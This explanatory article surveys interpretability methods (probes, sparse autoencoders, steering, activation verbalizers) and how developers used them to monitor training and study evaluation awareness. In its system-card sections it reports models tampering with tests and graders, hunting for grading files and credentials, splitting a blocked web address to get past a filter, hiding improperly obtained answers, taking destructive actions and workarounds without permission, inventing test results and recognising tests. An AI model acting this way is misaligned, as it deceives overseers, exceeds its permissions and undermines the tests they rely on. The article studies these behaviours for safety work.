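# Can interpretability become useful enough to inform how AI models are trained and tested?

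## What does it mean for interpretability to inform training and testing?

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies how a neural network arrives at its output. The networks discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models take in text and produce more text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to improve the output. When training finishes, nobody can tell what the model has learned by looking at the weights. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the internal parts and computations that produce it.

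Developers can train and test models without interpretability, and mostly do. They adjust the data or the rewards, read what the model writes, and adjust again. Interpretability would add evidence about what happens inside the network while it writes. It is an open question whether that evidence can become good enough, and cheap enough, for developers to act on. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "useful".

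### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations vary with the prompt and contain the information the model has computed about it.

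Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations that researchers read most often belong to the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. With x for the vector as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

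x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information from one token's position to another, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything added so far. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate this whole space, along with the weights that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything, so researchers look for *directions* instead.

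### The stages of training

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and each update makes the actual next token slightly more likely. The later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction on examples of good responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A common version is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer who learns something from a model's internals could intervene at any of these stages by dropping documents from pretraining, repairing faulty fine-tuning examples, removing misleading preference pairs,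 or changing what the grader rewards.

### Probes and directions

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. Take an activation vector h. The probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive score means that the property is present. To build a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activations, and fit w and b so that the scores match the labels. The model itself stays frozen throughout.

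There is an even simpler way to get w, which is to average the activations of each group and subtract:

w = (mean with the property) − (mean without it)

This is the *difference-in-means* direction. As a two-dimensional example, suppose four prompts that ask for harmful help produce the activations (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (4, 0), and four harmless prompts produce (1, 2), (2, 3), (0, 3) and (1, 4). The harmful mean is (4, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 3), so w = (3, −2). The point halfway between the means is (2.5, 2), and setting b = −3.5 makes the score there zero. All four harmful prompts then score above zero and all four harmless ones below. A new prompt with the activation (3, 2) scores 3×3 − 2×2 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. It doesn't flag a prompt at (2, 2), which scores −1.5. Real activations have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same and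 takes very little compute compared with running the model.

However, a probe only shows what someone can decode from the activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, stresses that high accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information. If the harmful prompts in the example all happened to be short, the probe might be measuring length.

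*Steering* goes a step further and changes the activations:

h → h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how far the activation moves along it. For the flagged prompt at (3, 2), using v = (3, −2) and α = −0.5 moves the activation to (1.5, 3) and lowers its score to −5. The drop in score follows from the algebra, but if the model's answer changes too, the direction has some causal effect on behaviour. Steering needs no retraining, and switching it off restores the original model. But α has to be set by trial and error, and if v overlaps with other concepts, steering disturbs those as well.

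### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody already thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does without labels. On the usual account, a network stores far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, with the result that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

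a = σ(h·W₁ + b₁)

ĥ = a·W₂ + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The list a gives the strength of each dictionary direction, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. The rows of W₂ are the directions, known as SAE *features*. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term adds up the strengths, which penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

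A small example shows what the second term does. Let h = (4, 3), and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can write h as 4 of the first direction plus 3 of the second, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of (0.8, 0.6) alone, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct h perfectly, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that this feature corresponds to a single concept, and they then label it, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

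SAEs have drawbacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the activation vector, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for every layer they want to study. Some features never activate, and others are broad and crowd out more specific ones. The rebuilt activations ĥ also never exactly match the originals h, so an analysis of ĥ can differ from what the model does.

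### Verbalizers

The newest tools are *activation verbalizers*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. There are two main designs.

One design answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the verbalizer a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder they add the activation v that they want to read, scaled to the size of the vector h already there:

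h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This is steering used for a different purpose. The training set has about a million examples whose right answers are known from the text that produced the activations. They include questions about a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words just before or after. Training a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

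The other design needs no known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Both train to make the average error as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

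If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction is less accurate. The natural measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Initial training on text summaries brings the pair's score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

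That loss does not reward truth, and the descriptions contain invented details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is more reliable than the specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be right if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. The method also takes a lot of computation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. This rules out using it to read every token of a long transcript or monitor a whole training run.

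### Black-box and white-box tests

All of these tools need access to the inside of the model. A *black-box test* uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. A *white-box test* also uses activations or weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, works on any design, needs the least access, and observes the behaviour that people will encounter. Anyone can repeat it by sending the prompts again. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what behaviour emerges. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

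The disagreement is largely about whether models behave the same way in tests as in use. If they do, it is hard to improve on observing outputs. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently there, a black-box test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it seems, and examining the model's internals can add information. White-box methods also face a practical obstacle, because outsiders can apply most of them only to models whose weights are public, and developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private.

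### Useful enough for what?

"Useful" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The method finds something true about the model.
2. The finding changes a decision about data, training or release.
3. No cheaper method would have served as well.

Most interpretability papers aim at a true finding. Developers with a deadline care about the other two.

In a hypothetical case, a company notices that its coding assistant, when asked to repair a failing program, sometimes rewrites the tests so that they pass. This happens in 4% of tasks. The interpretability team trains a probe that detects the behaviour from activations just before it starts. Steering against the probe's direction makes the behaviour rarer, which confirms the finding. The team then runs the probe over the fine-tuning data, where it flags 3,000 examples whose solutions tamper with the tests. The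 company deletes them and retrains, and the rate falls to 0.5%. The finding has changed a decision about training data.

Then a colleague searches the same data for solutions that modify any file with "test" in its name. The search takes ten minutes and returns 2,950 of the 3,000 examples. A model retrained without those examples also cheats 0.5% of the time, so the probe was accurate but unnecessary.

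The conclusion would be different if the bad examples hard-coded the expected answers in the program instead of touching the test files. The file search would find nothing, because these examples look like ordinary solutions. If the probe still caught them and a second language model reading them did not, the white-box method would be worth using.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A short script comparing the language of each prompt with that of its response would have flagged the same data. But someone has to think of writing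 that script, and a tool that supplies the right hypothesis can save more time than the search itself takes.

Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the field doesn't need to invent its own measure of usefulness, because decision theory already provides a standard way to quantify it. The value of information is how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision, so information that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing.

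Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100 units, and holding back any model, flawed or not, causes a loss of 20. With no test, the developer should release the model, for an expected loss of 10. With a perfect white-box test, the developer would hold back only flawed models, for an expected loss of 2, so the test is worth 8. But if the developer already has a black-box test that catches 90% of flawed models with no false alarms, the expected loss is already down to 2.8, and adding the perfect white-box test saves only 0.8. The white-box test is equally accurate in both cases, but it is worth 90% less in the second because the black-box test already catches most of the flawed models.

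### The case for "actionable" interpretability

Some of the pressure for findings to be useful as well as true comes from interpretability researchers themselves. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. They call work *actionable* if its insights inform actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they count a decision as an action only if people would not otherwise have made it. This definition comes close to requiring that a finding change a decision.

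They rate interpretability work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to full implementation details at the top. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. Early studies that described parts of a transformer as a kind of memory score low on both. Later researchers built on them to develop methods for editing a model's stored facts, and those methods score high on both.

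Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods compared with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and note that ordinary techniques often do better on at least one steering benchmark.

Incentives are one proposed reason that so little interpretability work is actionable. A paper can get published for a new method without any application, while reviewers may dismiss a good application as mere engineering. Other proposed reasons are that many studies use small models and toy tasks, and that outsiders find the tools hard to use. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

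Interpretability has already influenced some training and model design. In robot learning, one group estimated how much each training demonstration helped or hurt, and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a rival architecture to the transformer. However, the first example concerns robots, and neither involves an SAE or a verbalizer.

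Orgad and colleagues' boldest claim is that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, meaning that its goals match human ones, without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for as well as what it does. If they are right, interpretability is necessary, but it doesn't follow that today's tools are good enough. They say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem. They also concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

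Not everyone accepts the remedy. The interpretability researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work because nobody can predict which techniques will matter. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want a standard for judging research, not a ban on basic research. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues agree that explanations rarely influence real workflows, but they blame weak foundations. They argue that the field has not worked out how explanations should fit into a process that includes people, so more ad-hoc methods will not help.

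### What the citation record shows

The best evidence on influence comes from *From Insights to Actions*, by Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024). They built a graph of 185,384 papers around two leading language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

Interpretability research does well on citations. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field. But other researchers cited the influential papers mostly as background, less often for methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Survey respondents tended to think that progress would have been slower without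 the field, but not impossible, and respondents who worked in the field rated its impact lower than those who did not. In the same survey, 31% called interpretability unimportant for the engineering of large language models, the subject closest to training.

Orgad and colleagues read the study as showing that most citations do not credit interpretability work with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The large share of background citations makes this a fair inference, but the study did not measure it directly, because it sorted citations into background, methods and results, with no category for changes to a training run. But among papers from outside the field that relied heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over 33% proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability research never improves models.

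The study is a weaker counterexample for white-box tools than for the field as a whole, because it counts any work that seeks a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or its inner workings. Its examples of influence include datasets that test models for stereotypes, which are black-box tests. The sample also leaves out the big machine-learning conferences and most of what AI companies publish on their own sites, and only one respondent was a practitioner in industry who did not do research. Its papers stop in 2023, the year researchers first seriously applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and well before the current verbalizers. The closest thing to a record of use since then is what developers publish about their own models at release.

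## What have developers found by looking inside models before release?

Developers of large models usually publish each one with a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, contained more than 30 pages on the model's internals. Anthropic used white-box tools on Mythos Preview both to search the training run for problems and to explain bad behaviour that people had already noticed.

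### Monitoring training transcripts

Reinforcement learning produces a vast number of transcripts, records of what the model wrote and did on each task, and no team can read them all. Anthropic used SAE features to decide which ones deserved attention. The SAE covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the procedure went as follows:

1. Researchers listed concepts to watch for, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.
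2. An automated pipeline built pairs of texts that differed in whether a concept was present, and the researchers used the pairs to find matching SAE features. They also added features that had stood out in individual transcripts from other investigations.
3. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
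5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers threw out clusters where the feature had fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character into a story.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The features do a rough first sort of the transcripts, and most of the judgement comes in later steps. If 100,000 sampled transcripts resemble the calibration set, one feature flags roughly 1,000 of them, and 50 features could flag as many as 50,000. A percentile threshold flags some transcripts even when nothing is wrong, because every feature has a top 1%. And because the score is a maximum, one bad moment in a long transcript is enough to trigger a flag, but so is one stray spike.

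In one episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and found files with the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it found a roundabout way to run system commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did this. Both transcripts contain the suspicious commands in plain text, so a language model reading them would also have had a good chance of noticing the behaviour.

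A third episode makes a better case for looking inside. The task required deleting some files, but because of a bug in the training setup the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. The solution was valid, and a reviewer who checked only whether the files were empty would have seen nothing wrong. But a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered the idea. Anthropic worried that if the model represents an action as breaking an implied rule and then earns a high score for it, training may teach it to ignore rules more generally. Researchers have already seen training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

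Anthropic says that it sometimes mitigated problems found through this monitoring, but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. A researcher who reads a flagged transcript and fixes a broken task changes the training data. Penalising the model whenever the feature activated would reward any change that prevented the activation, even one that left the behaviour the same.

### Reckless actions and cover-ups

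Anthropic's staff also used early versions of Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and some of those sessions went wrong. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials in places it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

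SAE features for security risks activated at the first of these steps and grew stronger towards the end. Features for persisting after failure and for discovering a reward were also active. Anthropic speculates that the user's goal influenced the model more than its own assessment of the risk did. Neither the SAE nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as explicitly wrong, rather than risky.

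In a few rarer cases, early versions also hid what they had done. In one task, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that figure without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model accessed the answer by accident but concealed this deliberately. The two problems need different fixes, because a developer can prevent the accident by restricting access to the database, while the concealment comes from what the model has learned. The concealment could be caught without an SAE, since the model had written in its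 reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight." Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version.

### What steering did to destructive actions

The most careful experiment in the Mythos Preview card concerns actions by the model that are hard to undo and that the user had not authorized. Examples include deleting files, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

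The researchers collected real cases of destructive actions from internal Claude Code sessions, cut off each transcript just before the action, and had the model continue from there many times. They measured how often the continuations included a destructive action, which gave them a rate they could try to change. They noticed that the model was less likely to take a destructive action when it wrote out some reasoning first.

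They then steered the model with many vectors, including emotion vectors and persona vectors. The emotion vectors came from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The persona vectors came from comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to act with different personalities. For each vector, they compared the rate of destructive actions when they added it with the rate when they subtracted it.

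| Vectors added | Written reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

The careful personas had the effect one would hope for. The result for emotions is odd, since one might expect a calm model to be careful. Anthropic calls it somewhat unexpected and suggests a comparison with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. On this reading, positive vectors push the model to act at once, while under negative ones it is more inclined to stop and think.

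Steering can produce effects that have little to do with normal operation, so the researchers also looked at transcripts without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative and careful ones less active, before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model paused to reason. This matched the steering results, which makes the finding more convincing than either experiment would be alone. SAE features were harder to steer with, because strongly amplifying a feature for an unwanted action often suppressed the action.

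It is less clear what a developer should do with this. Training the model to reason before irreversible actions is a better remedy than making it more frustrated or paranoid, but developers could already see the link between reasoning and caution by sampling the model's outputs. The white-box work partly explains why the model sometimes skips the reasoning. Anthropic believes that destructive behaviour became much rarer and milder in the final version, but its account of the steering study doesn't connect that improvement to the study's results.

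### Tracing behaviour back to training data

The developers next asked where the bad behaviour came from. The pretrained model might already behave this way when placed in the middle of a coding session, or post-training might have made the behaviour worse.

To find out, researchers took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and let the pretrained model and the final post-trained model continue. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from a post-trained model's failures, which probably biases the result against post-training. Anthropic also points out that the text before the cut may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which the pretrained model then continues.

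The researchers mostly failed to explain these changes by looking inside the model, and could not trace them to particular internal representations. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which would not have happened if post-training had simply made a feature that causes cheating more active. The researchers also found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation had shifted.

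The researchers also used a much simpler method, searching the training data for exact matches to key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. In some cases they found data that had specifically reinforced very similar behaviour. Anthropic concluded that at least some of the changes are easier to understand through the data than through any general internal mechanism.

This is the strongest evidence in the card against relying on interpretability for training decisions. The company had its own model, a trained SAE and specialists, yet a text search was better at finding causes. The search terms came from the model's visible behaviour, so this step didn't need the model's internals. But the search was only partly successful, and it works only if the training examples share distinctive wording with the behaviour. It would miss many harmless-looking examples that together teach a bad habit.

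### From sampled transcripts to every transcript

Anthropic expanded this monitoring in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes probes that ran on every transcript for most of post-training. The probes were trained for each area of concern, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and test awareness. As before, Claude clustered the top-scoring transcripts and people read the worst ones. Anthropic again sometimes addressed the problems this review found but never trained on the scores.

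In the second stage, a copy of Claude with access to an activation verbalizer looked for places where the model's internal state did not match its stated reasoning. It examined the transcripts that the probes had flagged and others that people or monitoring systems had already identified as misaligned.

One of the more practical findings concerns a model that was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made one tool call, said that there was nothing relevant, and stopped. A probe for violating instructions flagged the transcript. The verbalizer's descriptions of the final message repeatedly mentioned a token budget about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left and never gave that reason in its text. If this reading is right, the fault lies in how the model tracks its budget rather than in a general tendency to stop early. A developer could test this by changing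 the budget counter that the model sees.

Other findings added less to what was already in the transcript. When a filter blocked the model from fetching a web address, the model split the address into pieces and tried again. Its reasoning described this step as a check on whether the network was reachable. The verbalizer's output described it as a trick to get past the filter, which most programmers would also have concluded from reading the command.

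The descriptions may contain invented details, and Anthropic warns that they show which concepts the model associates with a situation, not that the model is acting on them. The investigator was instructed to find mismatches in transcripts that already looked suspicious, so it could provide examples and hypotheses but not the rate of mismatches across the whole training run.

### A smaller role in later releases

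The effort did not keep growing. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had no separate section on model internals and included only a "lightweight" set of measurements of test awareness, using probes and direct questions to the model. Sonnet 5 was less capable than the company's best models, and Anthropic also left out some of its expensive human-run safety tests. Developers with limited resources will naturally focus on the models that could do the most harm.

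But the later cards for stronger models also gave less space to white-box work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers it in about five pages, as a check on whether the other alignment tests are reliable. This time, behavioural monitoring chose the transcripts first, and the investigator then used the verbalizer to look for what the visible text had left out, so the white-box tools were used to explain problems instead of finding them.

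The investigator's findings mainly concerned six things: graders, tests, attempts at manipulation, made-up facts that the model represented as made up, destructive actions that it represented as out of scope, and notes to its future sessions that the verbalizer described in terms of self-preservation.

The remaining group is the most interesting for anyone trying to repair the model. In one task, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database table. Its written reasoning mentioned two options, applying a workaround or handing the job back to the user, and the model applied the workaround without asking. Just before that step, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to approval that the user had never given. The same command could come from a model that ignores the need for permission or from one that wrongly represents permission as granted. The two faults may need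 different training examples, though Anthropic doesn't report trying any.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows the same approach and adds a five-point rating of how much each internal reading reveals about the model's motivations. It lists ten kinds of behaviour, such as leaving out a caveat that the model represents as important, or reasoning at length about a harmful action after apparently deciding to take it. In one coding conversation, the model reported test results although it had no way to run programs. The verbalizer described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. The transcript alone proves the results were false, and the internal reading suggests the model wasn't merely confused.

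Anthropic found the list consistent with earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment in it. All the activations came from an early snapshot, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Most of the white-box work on Opus 5 and all of the destructive-action experiments on Mythos Preview also used earlier versions. Early snapshots are useful to a team that wants to change the training, because there is still time to do it. They are weaker evidence about the model people will use, since its behaviour may have changed after the snapshot.

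### OpenAI's attribution method

OpenAI's published work instead starts with a known behaviour. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced emergent misalignment to an SAE feature for a "misaligned persona". A follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that weakened most after training on bad advice and found several linked to a helpful-assistant persona.

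Those studies compared a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning. Researchers picked the features whose activations had changed most and steered with each one to see whether it affected behaviour. This method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the problem. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) presents a method that needs only one model. "Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.

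They have the model answer the same prompts several times and collect pairs of good and bad answers to find directions whose removal would make the bad answer less likely. Let L be the loss on an answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. For a feature with direction d, the exact test sets the activation a along d to its average value ā·d and measures how much L goes up. This takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have 2 million features. For 35 pairs, or 70 answers, the exact test would take at least 140 million runs.

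The shortcut uses the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss as the activation changes. Training software can compute the gradient for all directions at once. Multiplying the slope along d by the distance from the average gives an estimate of the change in loss:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose an activation reaches 5 along a direction whose average is 1, and the loss on the bad answer falls by 0.2 for every unit along that direction. Then g·d = −0.2 and δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Resetting the activation to its average along that direction would raise the loss by about 0.8. With L as the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, this would multiply the bad answer's probability by about e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45. If the same calculation for the good answer gives 0.1, the difference of 0.7 measures how strongly the direction favours the bad answer over the good one. The researchers average this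 difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs. The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly constant between a and ā.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In each case, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering the model with them. Steering changed the behaviour for more of these features, and by a larger amount on average, than for the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

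The same feature ranked highest in both cases. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activate it most are political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary writing, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. A developer reading outputs would struggle to discover that two seemingly unrelated problems share a cause.

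However, the researchers report no change to a training run or a release as a result. One of their test cases was a model with a deliberately created flaw, and in such cases the developer already knows which training data to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in the mathematics than in where they describe using it. Anthropic also used gradients to find causally important features in Mythos Preview, but while examining a model it was about to give to customers. OpenAI's method identifies more precisely what caused a particular response, but it cannot be used to watch for problems that nobody has collected examples of.

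### Which decisions changed, and at what cost?

Anthropic made the most consequential release decision in these cards without relying on the model's internals. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because ordinary capability tests had revealed its hacking abilities. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were also evidence from models' behavior.

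Anthropic said it still trusted its behavioural tests of Mythos 5 despite the model's awareness of being tested, partly because suppressing the relevant internal representations changed behaviour only to a limited extent. The evidence that interpretability influenced training is the statement that staff sometimes fixed problems found by the monitoring, which meets the requirement that a finding change a decision. But Anthropic's accounts of the monitoring leave out how many problems staff fixed, what the fixes were, and how many of the problems an ordinary reading of the transcripts would have missed. Without those details, nobody outside the company can judge whether the probes were worth using.

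The accounts also give no figures for computing or staff time, but the designs suggest that linear probes add little computing. In a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and activation vectors of 10,000 entries, producing one token takes roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations. A linear probe adds about 20,000, or one ten-millionth as many. Even 100 probes would add only a thousandth of a percent, which helps explain how Anthropic could run them on every transcript.

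Verbalizers take far more compute. To measure test awareness in Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a verbalizer on 300 tokens from each transcript. If each description is 200 tokens long, the verbalizer generates 60,000 tokens per transcript, and a second model then grades the descriptions. The SAE and the verbalizer also have to be trained for the model being studied, and people still have to read the results.

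## Can internal signals show whether a model knows it is being tested?

Anthropic ran its verbalizer on Mythos 5 to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Awareness is *verbalized* if the model mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning, and *unverbalized* if only its internals show it. White-box tools are useful here because unverbalized awareness, by definition, doesn't appear in the text.

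### Why awareness weakens a test

A safety test puts a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct, and counts how often it behaves badly. Developers then expect a similar rate in real use. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, the real rate may be higher. In one test of Mythos 5, a pharmacy system was about to dispense the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be. It decided to escalate the problem, which was a good choice but is weak evidence of what it would do in a real pharmacy.

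Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), also from Apollo, puts this awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. It also reports that removing awareness makes covert harmful behaviour more common, while injecting it makes such behaviour less common. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about tests barely changed the answers of open-weight models.

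One developer has already withheld full test results over concerns about test awareness, without using any white-box evidence. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model often wrote that it recognised them as tests. The company expected that the model also often recognised tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real extreme situations.

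That decision was possible because the model mentioned the tests. A later model might recognise them just as often and not mention it. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only those would have concluded that awareness had dropped.

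Asking a model after a test whether it knew it was being tested is easy and requires no access to its internals, but the question may prompt the model to consider a possibility it had not considered during the test. Internal readings could in principle avoid this problem because they come from the original interaction.

### Reading awareness from activations

Anthropic looked for unverbalized awareness of being tested in its automated behavioural audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model invents situations and plays the user. A language model first removed transcripts whose scenario openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The researchers then applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. Another model graded the descriptions for signs of awareness, such as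 a reference to a simulated safety evaluation.

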